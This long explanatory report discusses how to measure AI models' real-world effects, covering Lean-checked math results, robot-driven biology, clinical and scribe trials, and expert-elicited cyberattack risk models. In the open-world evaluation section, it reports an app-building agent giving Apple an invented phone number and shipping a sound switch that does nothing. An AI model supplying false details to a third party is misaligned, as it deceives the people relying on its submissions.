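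A low success rate on open problems can still produce a lot of new mathematics when a failed attempt wastes little more than computing time. Solving 372 out of 4,000 is a 9% success rate, which would look poor as a benchmark score, but each result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026).

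Finding the successes also takes little work if a computer can check them. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs so that a program can verify every step. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that OpenAI had put 300 of the main results into Lean, about 42% of the 719 manuscripts left after it withdrew three over a sign error.

People still have to check that the code in the Lean proofs states the problem mathematicians had in mind. If the original question is about all whole numbers and the code covers only even ones, a correct proof still leaves the question open. This check is usually much quicker than checking a proof by hand, because the statement is far shorter. According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had yet compared the formal statements with the originals four days after the release.

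The other 419 manuscripts, which have no Lean code, need much more work to check. OpenAI warned that results without Lean code might contain errors, and it soon had to repair more than a dozen manuscripts. If each of the 419 took a specialist a week to check, one person would need more than eight years. Signal Desk notes that this work falls on people outside OpenAI. Software teams face the same kind of backlog when programmers write code faster than colleagues can review it. The backlog of manuscripts would shrink quickly if models also wrote the missing Lean code.

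Mathematicians expect to need years to make sense of the release. Checking shows that a theorem is true, but they also want to know why it is true and whether the method works elsewhere. How much this slows discovery depends on whether people or models take the next step. People first have to understand the new results, but models can build on a checked theorem straight away, so mathematics could move ahead faster than anyone can follow if models do the work.

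### Biology: faster rounds with robots

Laboratory biology has no equivalent of Lean, so scientists still have to test good ideas by experiment. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a project with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. GPT-5 proposed changes to a common method for joining and copying pieces of DNA, scientists tested them, and the model used the results to propose more. The best version produced 79 times as many correct copies as the original method from the same amount of DNA.

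A 79-fold improvement in one step does not necessarily speed up anything else. A scientist who needs one correct copy and already gets ten gains nothing from getting 790. But someone who needs a million different variants could gain a great deal, because the number of copies may be the bottleneck.

The project also shows why some parts of biology suit AI better than others. The scientists could finish an experiment in one or two days, and they had a clear number to improve and a harmless test system. Even so, many of the model's early successes shrank when the scientists repeated the tests, and the gains are specific to this setup.

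In a second project, robots did most of the physical work. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes connecting GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The model designed mixtures for making proteins without living cells, the robots tested them, and the model used the measurements to design the next round. The best mixture made a standard test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698.

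*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) reports 29,527 different mixtures in six rounds, while OpenAI's announcement puts the number above 36,000. Either figure is far more than a team could reasonably test by hand, so automation increased the number of experiments.

It is harder to tell how much the model's reasoning contributed. Before the fourth round, the researchers gave the model internet access, data analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. They themselves also improved two of the main ingredients. Performance jumped in that round, but too much had changed to credit the model alone. The 40% saving is also measured against another team's published result rather than against scientists or simpler software using the same robots.

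Smith and colleagues took six months to complete six rounds of experiments. Each mixture needed about 20 hours to react, so the six rounds could have taken little more than a week if the robots had tested every mixture in a round at once. During the six months, staff bought ingredients that the model had suggested, corrected problems with measuring small amounts of liquid, and loaded and unloaded the robots. Faster reasoning would have saved little of this time, but a model that needed three rounds instead of six could have saved much more.

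### Can models choose the right experiments?

Choosing better ideas to test could speed up research even in fields where experiments are slow. If one idea in ten works and each takes a month to test, a laboratory needs ten months on average to find one that works. A model that raised the success rate to one in five would halve that time without making any experiment faster.

There is little evidence that models with high scientific-reasoning scores are also good at forecasting scientific advances. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on advances made after their training data ended. Given four possible approaches to a problem, GPT-5.4 picked the one that had worked 79% of the time. But when asked whether a particular advance would happen by a certain date, it was right only 49% of the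 time, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time.

Wu and colleagues also asked the models to propose their own solutions, which another model scored out of ten. The average score for detail rose from 2.9 for GPT-4o to 6.2 for GPT-5.4, while the score for how closely a proposal matched the method that worked rose only from 2.2 to 3.3. Newer models therefore write much more convincing plans that are only slightly closer to what succeeded.

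The test is harsher than a real choice between experiments, because a proposal that differs from the published method might have worked too. Some questions also depend on a small detail. One was whether certain compounds would strengthen opioid painkillers in mice without worsening the side effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered no, although researchers found that they did. It also answered yes when asked whether the compounds would fail to strengthen the painkillers. A scientist could make the same mistake and still be good at judging which lines of research are promising.

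Forecasts also improved when Wu and colleagues let the models search for research published before their training data ended, but the gap didn't close. A laboratory could go further by giving a model the lab's unpublished results, including the failures.

### Drug development: years of waiting for patients

The choice of what to test matters most in drug development, because the tests take years. Before approval, a drug normally goes through three phases of clinical trials. In the first, researchers mainly check safety in a small number of people. In the second, they look for signs of benefit and a suitable dose, and in the third, they compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group. They have to recruit patients, treat them and wait for the results. If they want to know whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years, they have to follow patients for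 five years, whatever model they use.

AI could speed up the laboratory work that comes before clinical trials, but it could have a larger effect by improving the drugs that enter them. If a model helped raise the success rate from one candidate in ten to two in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many approved drugs, although each drug would still take as long.

A more effective drug may also need a smaller trial. The number of patients needed to detect a benefit falls with the square of the benefit's size, so a drug with twice the benefit needs about a quarter as many patients. This can shorten recruitment, but doctors must still follow each patient for just as long, and a small trial may miss rare side effects.

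It will take years to find out whether any of this happens. A drug that a model helped to design in 2026 might not finish its trials until the mid-2030s, when that model will be long obsolete. An evaluator could check sooner how many candidates pass the first two phases, but a drug that passes both can still fail in the third.

### Which discoveries can a score help to predict?

A reasoning score is most informative when the test resembles the real problem, a program can check the answer, and failed attempts waste little time or money. Much of mathematics and theoretical computer science meets these conditions. Even in these fields, evaluators should ask how many valuable problems a model can solve with repeated attempts, because a 9% success rate on open problems may be worth more than 96% on exam questions.

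In laboratory science, a score is more useful when the model's users can recognise bad advice and test its suggestions within a day or two. It is a poor guide to what novices can do in hands-on lab work. It is even worse at predicting how soon patients will get new drugs, since that depends mostly on the length of trials and on whether the model can pick drugs that work. A model's effect could still be large even if its score predicts little. A model only slightly better than today's drug companies at choosing candidates could save many lives, and a biology or chemistry exam might not detect that advantage.

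## Which studies can measure the effect directly?

A study of a model's operational effect has to compare what happens with the model to what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe both for the same piece of work, so every study has to estimate one of them. Randomised trials do this most reliably, but they are slow and expensive, and their results may not hold for other people, tasks or models. Cheaper designs are faster but more prone to error.

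### How the designs compare

*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews studies of AI in software and medicine. Several of these studies look at "scribes", programs that listen to a medical appointment and draft the doctor's notes. The table uses four examples from the review. Few studies publish their costs, so the last column mostly describes where the money or time goes.

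| Design | Example | Main bias | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | 238 doctors, each with one of two scribes or neither | People may not use the tool they receive, or may find a similar one elsewhere | High: months of work by many people |
| Staggered roll-out | An AI assistant in a study of 5,172 customer-support agents | Teams that get the tool first may differ from the rest | Low if the company already keeps good records |
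| Before-and-after records | 332 doctors who gained access to a scribe | Other things may change at the same time | Low |
| Transcript analysis | Programmers' sessions with coding agents | The time without AI is an estimate | Low: mostly computing |
| Survey | 252 doctors asked whether a scribe saved time | People misjudge how much time they save | Low: minutes per person |
| Open-world evaluation | An agent that builds and publishes an iPhone app | Very few attempts and no comparison group | About $1,000 here, and over $10,000 for some others |

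In the before-and-after study, doctors' average time per note fell by 57 seconds, from 5.1 to 4.2 minutes. But after eight weeks they were using the scribe for only 15% of their notes. If the average covers all their notes and the scribe caused the whole fall, it must have saved over six minutes on each note it drafted, which is more time than the average note took before. Doctors may have used it for their longest notes, or something else may have changed during those weeks.

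A staggered roll-out partly solves this problem because teams still waiting for the tool serve as a comparison. Suppose one office gets an AI assistant in March and another in June. Between February and May, the first office's output rises by 20% and the second's by 8%. The estimated effect is 12 percentage points, assuming the first office would also have improved by about 8% without the tool. That assumption may be false if managers gave the tool to their keenest team first. In the customer-support study, productivity rose by 15% on average, with larger gains for less experienced agents.

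Surveys are the weakest way to measure time. In the study of 252 doctors, 86.5% thought they were spending less time on notes, but Lobentanzer reports that those beliefs were not associated overall with the changes in their records. Surveys are more useful for learning what records don't show, such as why somebody stopped using a tool.

### Estimating time saved from transcripts

Programmers who work with an AI agent leave a transcript of every instruction, reply and command. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists automated analysis of these transcripts among the alternatives to its developer trials.

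In a simple version of the method, a second model reads the transcript and estimates how long a skilled person would have needed without AI. The analyst then compares this with the time the programmer spent. If the model estimates three hours and the transcript covers 40 minutes of the programmer's attention, the work seems to have gone 4.5 times as fast.

That result depends on facts that aren't in the transcript. If the programmer spent another hour fixing the code the next day, the true total is 100 minutes and the speedup is 1.8. If the programmer also knew the code well enough to do the task by hand in 90 minutes, AI made the work slower. Work that nobody would have done by hand also inflates the estimate.

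However, the method has the advantage of covering people's normal work without requiring anyone to give up AI for the study. An analyst can also check the estimates by timing people as they do a random sample of the tasks without AI. The sample has to be random because people might otherwise choose the tasks that are easiest by hand.

### Giving an agent a real project

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, describe a different kind of study, the open-world evaluation. Researchers give an agent one or a few long tasks, usually in a real setting, and then read the records of what it did. They may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability they are testing, such as a form that only a human may complete. They aim to find out what an agent can do under good conditions, as an early warning of what may soon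 be common.

In the first trial, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple breathing-exercise app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It wrote the app, published a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted everything in about 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later. People had to step in five times, but only once because of a mistake by the agent, which had lost track of a password it already had.

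The trial cost about $1,000. The agent spent only $25 of that on building and submitting the app, and the rest on checking whether Apple had replied. An agent that worked instantly would have published the app only 45 minutes sooner, because Apple's review took up nearly all of the time. A coding benchmark would have measured neither the cost of checking nor the time spent in review.

The records also showed problems that were not evident from the successful outcome. The agent had given Apple an invented phone number, and the finished app has a sound switch that does nothing.

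An open-world evaluation has no comparison group, so it can't measure uplift. A single success is also weak evidence of reliability, because an agent that succeeds only one time in twenty may happen to succeed on its only attempt. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend reporting every human intervention and, where possible, success rates for a given budget.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial from the same project, with harder work. It gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents completed all the engineering without help. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

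The agents proposed sensible ideas but dropped them after tests on small or artificial datasets. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, they mostly added caveats instead of changing the research. They also left more than half of the money unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in much the same way.

The two failures in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) can't establish how often agents fail, since an agent that succeeds half the time would fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their well-known position in the debate about AI improving itself could have influenced the study. They recruited collaborators with other views and published the reviews. The team spent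 over 100 hours reading the agents' records, so the experts' time may well have been worth more than the computing.

### The choices that decide what a trial means

A randomised trial can assign AI to tasks, people or whole organisations. METR's developer trials assigned it to tasks, which let METR compare each developer's work with AI to the same developer's work without it. This design requires fewer people, but a developer who works without AI half the time can hardly reorganise their work around it. A trial that assigns AI to whole companies can capture the gains from reorganising, but it may need hundreds of companies.

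Randomising which tasks get AI also fails if people apply what they learn from it to the other tasks. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model that commented on clinicians' notes at 16 clinics in Kenya. Clinicians might remember its advice about one patient when treating the next, which would hide part of the effect, so the researchers randomised the 103 clinicians instead of their 9,691 patients.

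This made each patient less informative, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. A standard formula gives the number of independent patients that would provide the same information:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of patients, m is the number per clinician, and ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between clinicians. The main analysis had 9,347 patients, about 91 per clinician. If ρ were only 0.01, these patients would provide as much information as about 4,900 independent patients.

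The next choice is which tools the comparison group may use. In the novice biology trial, both groups had the internet, so the trial measured what models add to a web search. If the comparison group has last year's model, the trial measures the benefit of upgrading from it. Arranging a comparison group with no AI is getting harder as companies build models into search engines and office software. Even in the Kenyan trial, a configuration error briefly gave some of the comparison group access to the model.

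The choice of tasks can reverse the result. In a trial that Lobentanzer describes, programmers were all given the same short task, building a small web server from scratch, and those with GitHub Copilot finished 56% faster than those without it. In METR's first trial, developers worked on large projects they knew well, and AI slowed them down.

The choice of outcome matters just as much. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians with AI had 1.71 times the odds of writing an appropriate treatment plan, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the odds of failure by 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The model may have prevented some failures or made no difference.

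Deaths and hospital stays matter more than either measure, but only 33 occurred among all the patients. Detecting a modest change in such rare events could take more than 100,000 patients. Evaluators often have to choose between a common outcome that may not matter much and an important one that is too rare to measure.

A study that measures a narrow outcome can also miss extra work elsewhere. In one study of an AI scribe, doctors spent about 46 seconds less per patient on notes but more time on medical records after hours.

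Trials also differ in how long people have to learn the tool and how much they use it. In the randomised scribe trial, doctors with the better of the two tools spent 9.5% less time on notes, even though doctors used the tools in only about a third of their visits. If the scribe made no difference to the other visits, it saved nearly 30% of the time when a doctor did use it:

effect of using the tool = effect of having access / share of visits in which doctors used it

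A hospital deciding whether to buy the scribe needs the 9.5% figure, because many of its own doctors will probably ignore the tool too. A doctor who plans to use it at every visit needs a figure closer to 30%, but may gain less than that if the doctors in the trial used it mainly for visits where it helped most. Usage stayed low throughout the trial, so simply running the trial longer might not have raised it.

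Finally, the model may be out of date before the results appear. The Kenyan trial stopped enrolling patients in July 2025, and its results came out in June 2026. If the best models' time horizon on METR's mostly software tasks doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow more than eightfold in that time. Evaluators could keep a trial running, replace the model whenever a better one appears, and analyse each period separately. Findings about people, such as how often doctors ignore advice, may stay valid longer than findings about what a model gets right.

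### One trial, several effects

A large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows how much the choice of outcome matters. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. In the trial's AI group, an AI system gave each woman's images a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read images scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on images scored 8 to 10.

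*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for almost 106,000 women. The workload figures come from an earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues).

| Measure | With AI | Without AI | Question it answers |
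|---|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists (interim) | 46,345 | 83,231 | How many readings does the programme need? |
| Share of known cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% | How many of the cancers that came to light did screening catch? |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% | Does AI cause more false alarms? |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | How many women learn they have cancer after a clear result? |

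The number of readings fell by 44%, but the work didn't necessarily fall by as much. If each reading took 20% longer because the radiologist also had to consider the AI system's marks, the total reading time would fall by only 33%. The saving also depends on the usual procedure, because a country where one radiologist reads each mammogram has no second reading to eliminate.

The detection figures need more careful interpretation. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that screening found 338 of 420 known cancers in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the other. Known cancers are those found at screening or diagnosed in the following two years. The groups were almost the same size, and random assignment should have given them similar numbers of women with cancer. Yet screening with AI found 76 more cancers, while only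 11 fewer were diagnosed later (82 versus 93).

Some of the other 65 may be due to chance. Some may be cancers that would have appeared after the two years, so finding them sooner could help. Others may be cancers that would never have caused harm, in which case women had treatment they didn't need. Even if the number diagnosed later had stayed at 93, the detection rate in the AI group would still have risen to 78.4%. Most of the improvement in that rate is therefore not evidence that screening missed fewer dangerous cancers. Later screening rounds should help distinguish these explanations, because the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find if the system found them earlier.

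ecancer presents the 12% fall in cancers between screenings as an established benefit, but the 95% interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to answer a different question, which was whether women would be worse off when radiologists did fewer readings. The researchers had decided beforehand that up to 20% more of these cancers would be acceptable. The whole interval is below that limit, so the trial succeeded even though it didn't prove a reduction.

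None of these figures shows whether fewer women die of breast cancer. Measuring that would take a longer trial. The results also come from one AI system, one type of X-ray machine and mostly experienced radiologists. The trial began in 2021, so a clinic that buys a system today will probably get a different one.

### When the model does well and its users do badly

In the mammography trial, trained radiologists received the system's output in a fixed form, but members of the public who ask a chatbot about their symptoms have to decide what to tell it and which parts of the answer to trust. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of use.

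Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, and 1,298 people in the UK each received one or two. They had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three randomly chosen groups each used a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The fourth group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a web search or their own knowledge.

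When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The group without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with the people using the models.

The transcripts show that information was lost at two points. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, and when they didn't, it was often because people had left out important symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Second, people failed to pick out the good suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. The conditions in people's final answers were right 39% of the time, only slightly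 better than choosing from the model's suggestions at random.

The models did less well at deciding what to do. On their own, they chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using them did so at most 44.2% of the time, about as often as the group without a chatbot. In one case, two people sent almost the same description of symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

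Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human users could have predicted these failures. They gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions for a scenario while its users scored below 20% on the scenario. They also replaced the users with a model that played the patient. These simulated users did better than the real ones, and their results were only weakly related to the real users' results.

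The participants weren't ill, so they may have tried less hard than people worried about their own health. The models are also old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms. Researchers would have to repeat the study with people to find out, because a higher exam score wouldn't show it.

### Observing AI in use on a larger scale

Repeating such studies for every new model would be expensive for any one hospital or company. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) proposes sharing the work through the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University. FRAME plans to recruit thousands of people to work through realistic tasks online with commercial AI systems. Participants would report what they did with the answers, including when they corrected or ignored them, or gave up. FRAME would also record how many steps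 each person took and whether they went back to their old way of working.

A program would give the same systems the same tasks through scripted conversations. Comparing these results with those from real users would show how much performance depends on the user, as in the chatbot study. FRAME would have both people and an AI model classify the results, to show where automatic scoring misses what people notice.

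FRAME then plans to regularly publish six kinds of figures: how much people use a system, how they work with it, how well it serves different groups, signs of harm, value to organisations, and longer-term effects on society. A hospital could use them to find out, for example, whether nurses spend longer checking a system's answers than they would doing the work themselves.

FRAME is still a plan and has no results. Its participants would work on invented tasks instead of their own jobs, partly to protect private data, so adoption and waiting times could differ from those in a real workplace. Organisations would sponsor trials, though Schwartz and Waters say sponsors would have no control over methods or publication. To measure an operational effect, FRAME would also need a comparable group doing the same tasks without the AI system. With that group and a permanent pool of participants, it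 could repeat the same trial each time a new model came out.

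## How can an evaluator estimate the effect before a model is deployed?

Before anyone uses a model at work, an evaluator can only estimate its effect. One way is to divide the loop into steps, judge how the model would change each step, and calculate the effect on the whole loop. The answer is usually rough, but the calculation can show which missing fact matters most.

The procedure has seven steps:

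1. Name the loop and the outcome that matters, such as days from request to release.
2. Map the loop's steps, with the time, volume and failure rate of each.
3. Find the bottleneck.
4. Match the test's tasks to the steps they resemble.
5. Discount the score for output that nobody can use and for people who won't use the model.
6. Carry the uncertainty in each number through to the result.
7. Publish a prediction that later records could prove wrong.

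The first and fourth steps draw on research into how organisations test AI tools, and the fifth draws on METR's study of code that passes tests but fails review. The other steps come mostly from models of cyberattack risk and from forecasting.

### Choosing the outcome and the test

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes how to turn people's concerns about a tool into things an evaluator can observe. In the paper's example, managers at a rail company considering an AI tool that ranks job applicants want to know whether it would save staff time or create rework. The evaluator treats this as a question about productivity and looks for something to count, such as staff hours per job filled, including time spent on corrections.

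The result is a "Context Brief", which covers the workflow, the people affected, the decision that depends on the evaluation and the main uncertainties. It also separates questions an evaluator can answer by testing the model from those that require watching people use it. For example, an evaluator could check in advance whether a hiring tool ranks qualified applicants highly, but not whether busy recruiters will stop reading after the first few names.

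Evaluators should take the times and volumes for the map from telemetry (records that systems produce automatically) where it exists. A language model can help by summarising company documents, but Holmes and colleagues expect that evaluators will usually have to ask staff about time pressure and informal workarounds. For example, a process chart may show a two-day wait for review even though programmers with an urgent change message a colleague and get approval within an hour.

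For the fourth step, *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn real work into test scenarios. The researchers, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and Carnegie Mellon University, gave financial services experts a worksheet with six headings: use case, sector, users, intended outcomes, expected impacts and measures of success. The experts' examples included making software developers more productive and drafting reports of suspicious transactions.

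A language model then expanded these examples into 107 scenarios. It wrote titles and descriptions, added users, benefits, risks and measures, and then wrote a full story and a goal for each test. People reviewed its work after every stage. Choong and colleagues prepared the scenarios for later evaluations, so it isn't yet known whether they predict effects better than an ordinary benchmark does.

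An evaluator who has to use existing benchmarks should apply each score only to the steps that resemble the benchmark's tasks. SWE-bench, for example, can inform an estimate for writing code but not for the wait for a release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly advises AI companies assessing misuse to map a possible attack stage by stage and look for the bottlenecks where AI could help most. Rodriguez and colleagues did this with past cyberattacks.

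### A worked estimate for the software team

The ten-day software cycle from earlier, in which writing takes three days and the wait for review takes two, makes a simple illustration with invented numbers. A new model scores 80% on a benchmark whose tasks resemble the team's own. Prompting the model and checking its work take half a day, and if it fails, a programmer writes the change by hand in three days:

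writing time = 0.5 + (1 − success rate) × 3

If the 80% score is the real success rate, writing time falls to 1.1 days and the cycle to 8.1. But METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests. If the same is true here, the success rate is 40%, writing takes 2.3 days and the cycle takes 9.3. The table compares this estimate with other possibilities.

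| Assumption | Writing | Wait for review | Whole cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3 days | 2 days | 10 days |
| 80% of changes are usable | 1.1 days | 2 days | 8.1 days |
| 40% are usable | 2.3 days | 2 days | 9.3 days |
| 40% are usable, and another 40% need a half-day repair | 1.3 days | 2 days | 8.3 days |
| 40% are usable, and extra changes lengthen the review queue | 2.3 days | 2.7 days | 10 days |
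| No AI writing, but a shorter wait for review | 3 days | 0.5 days | 8.5 days |

An evaluator can also discount too much for unusable output. If programmers can repair the rejected changes in half a day instead of starting again, most of the original gain returns. But an extra 0.7 days in the review queue would cancel the gain in the 9.3-day case.

Partial adoption reduces the effect further. If the programmers use the model for half of their changes, the average cycle takes 9.65 days instead of 9.3.

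The evaluator can also use this calculation to decide what to measure next. If reviewers accept only half of the changes that pass, raising the model's score from 80% to 100% would shorten the cycle to 9 days. Keeping the score at 80% but raising the accepted share from 50% to 75% would shorten it to 8.7 days. Having reviewers judge 30 of the model's changes would therefore be more useful than running another coding benchmark.

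### Carrying the uncertainty through

The evaluator doesn't know the exact accepted share or the exact extra wait for review. Suppose three values of each seem equally likely. The table gives the cycle length for every combination, assuming the team uses the model for all its changes.

| Share of passing changes that reviewers accept | No extra wait | 0.4 days extra | 0.8 days extra |
|---|---|---|---|
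| 30% | 9.8 days | 10.2 days | 10.6 days |
| 50% | 9.3 days | 9.7 days | 10.1 days |
| 70% | 8.8 days | 9.2 days | 9.6 days |

The average is 9.7 days, but the model makes the cycle longer in three of the nine combinations, a risk that a manager who saw only the average would miss.

The two unknowns are unrelated in the table but may be related in practice. Programmers may submit more changes when the model writes good ones, so a high accepted share would come with a long queue. The likely results would then lie along the diagonal from 9.8 to 9.6 days, and the model would almost certainly help a little. But if bad changes make the queue long, the likely results range from 10.6 to 8.8 days. The average is 9.7 days in both cases.

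Larger risk models have many more such links. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that ten uncertain numbers form 45 pairs, and the numbers in any pair might be related. Most current risk models assume that none are, although an AI model that is good at writing malware, for example, is probably also good at hiding it.

### From a Cybench score to an attacker's chance of success

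SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, uses a similar procedure for cyberattacks. The hardest part is connecting test items to the steps of a real attack, because no benchmark measures how often criminals succeed. SaferAI asks experts to make that connection.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) starts with one step of an imagined attack on a large American company. A criminal group has already tricked an employee with a targeted email and now has to create and install malware. Forecasters in another study had given the group a 25% chance of succeeding at this step without AI.

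The researchers chose five Cybench puzzles, which had taken the fastest human teams from 7 minutes to 5.5 hours. For each puzzle, the experts assumed it was the hardest one a model could reliably solve, and estimated the group's chance of success with that model's help. They wrote down their estimates, discussed them in one of two discussion groups, and revised them.

The experts thought the models of the time would raise the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. They estimated 40% to 65% for a model that could solve nearly all of Cybench. If nothing else about the attack changed, the whole attack would then be 1.6 to 2.6 times as likely to succeed.

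Much of that range comes from a disagreement between the two groups. For a puzzle that had taken people 42 minutes, one group's final estimates were between 35% and 45%, while everyone in the other chose 27% or 28%. The first group thought many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. The second group thought that real malware development involves many connected problems that an isolated puzzle leaves out, and that few criminals know how to use a model well.

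The two groups disagree about what solving a puzzle shows, so more puzzles wouldn't settle the disagreement. Murray and colleagues recommend tests closer to the real task, such as uplift studies.

The study was a small pilot. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the task. The experts had 15 minutes per puzzle and saw the puzzles in order of difficulty, which some felt had raised their estimates.

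Models such as Claude Mythos Preview have since reached the level the experts had to imagine, so the 40% to 65% range should now apply to any criminal group that can use such a model without its safeguards. This estimate is hard to check, because criminals reveal little about their attacks and almost nothing about the ones that fail.

### Nine models of whole attacks

SaferAI's next project covered complete attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine types, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They estimate the yearly damage from each type as:

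yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance that an attack succeeds depends on a series of steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. These steps include getting into a network, gaining higher access rights, and moving from one machine to another. Experts estimate the chance that each step succeeds, assuming the previous one has. The researchers then multiply these chances together, because an attack succeeds only if every step does.

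An invented example shows how small changes multiply. Suppose 20 groups each make ten attempts a year, a tenth of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The yearly damage is $4 million. If AI raises the number of groups to 24, the attempts per group to 12 and the chance of success to 15%, the damage more than doubles to about $8.6 million, although no single factor rises by more than half.

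Murray and colleagues represent each type of attack as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each box holds an uncertain quantity and arrows show which quantities depend on which. The arrows run from scores on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, to the attack's steps and to quantities such as the number of attackers. BountyBench uses real flaws from programmes that pay outsiders to find them. When an analyst enters a new score, the computer updates every estimate that depends on it.

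Each expert gives a best guess for each quantity, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. A computer then picks an expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values to get a total. It repeats this many times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, and the spread of the totals shows how uncertain the result is. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, sets out the method for AI risks in general.

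The table gives some of the results, including two from SaferAI's online summary, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. "Current AI" means the best models of late 2025.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does current AI increase the damage? | Yes in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur invoice fraud |
| Which of the four factors drives the increase? | It varies, but it is never the number of attempts per attacker |
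| Where do ransomware attacks on small companies tend to fail? | Without AI, gaining higher access rights is a bigger obstacle than moving between machines. With current AI, the order reverses |
| Which benchmark score affects the estimated damage more? | BountyBench, perhaps because its tasks are harder and more realistic |

The third result matters to defenders. A company that uses last year's attacks to decide which step to defend may strengthen the wrong one.

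### How much do the estimates depend on who makes them?

Getting these estimates from people is expensive. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Their estimates covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small companies, and collecting them cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

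In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts'. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total damage was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one.

The people making the estimates also disagreed, much more about quantities than about probabilities, and even more when they had to imagine stronger models. One person seems to have overlooked the starting value for attackers without AI, and gave an estimate for attackers with AI that was only a third of it. Another gave the same answer however hard the puzzle was.

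In two of the scenarios, large-company ransomware and state espionage, current AI seems to reduce the damage. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But part of the estimated reduction comes from the experts often giving ranges that were too narrow, which left out rare, expensive attacks. If nine in ten attacks cost $100,000 and one in ten costs $5 million, the average is $590,000. An estimator who leaves out the expensive case lowers the average to $100,000, even though the typical attack costs the same as before.

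### Starting from the bottleneck

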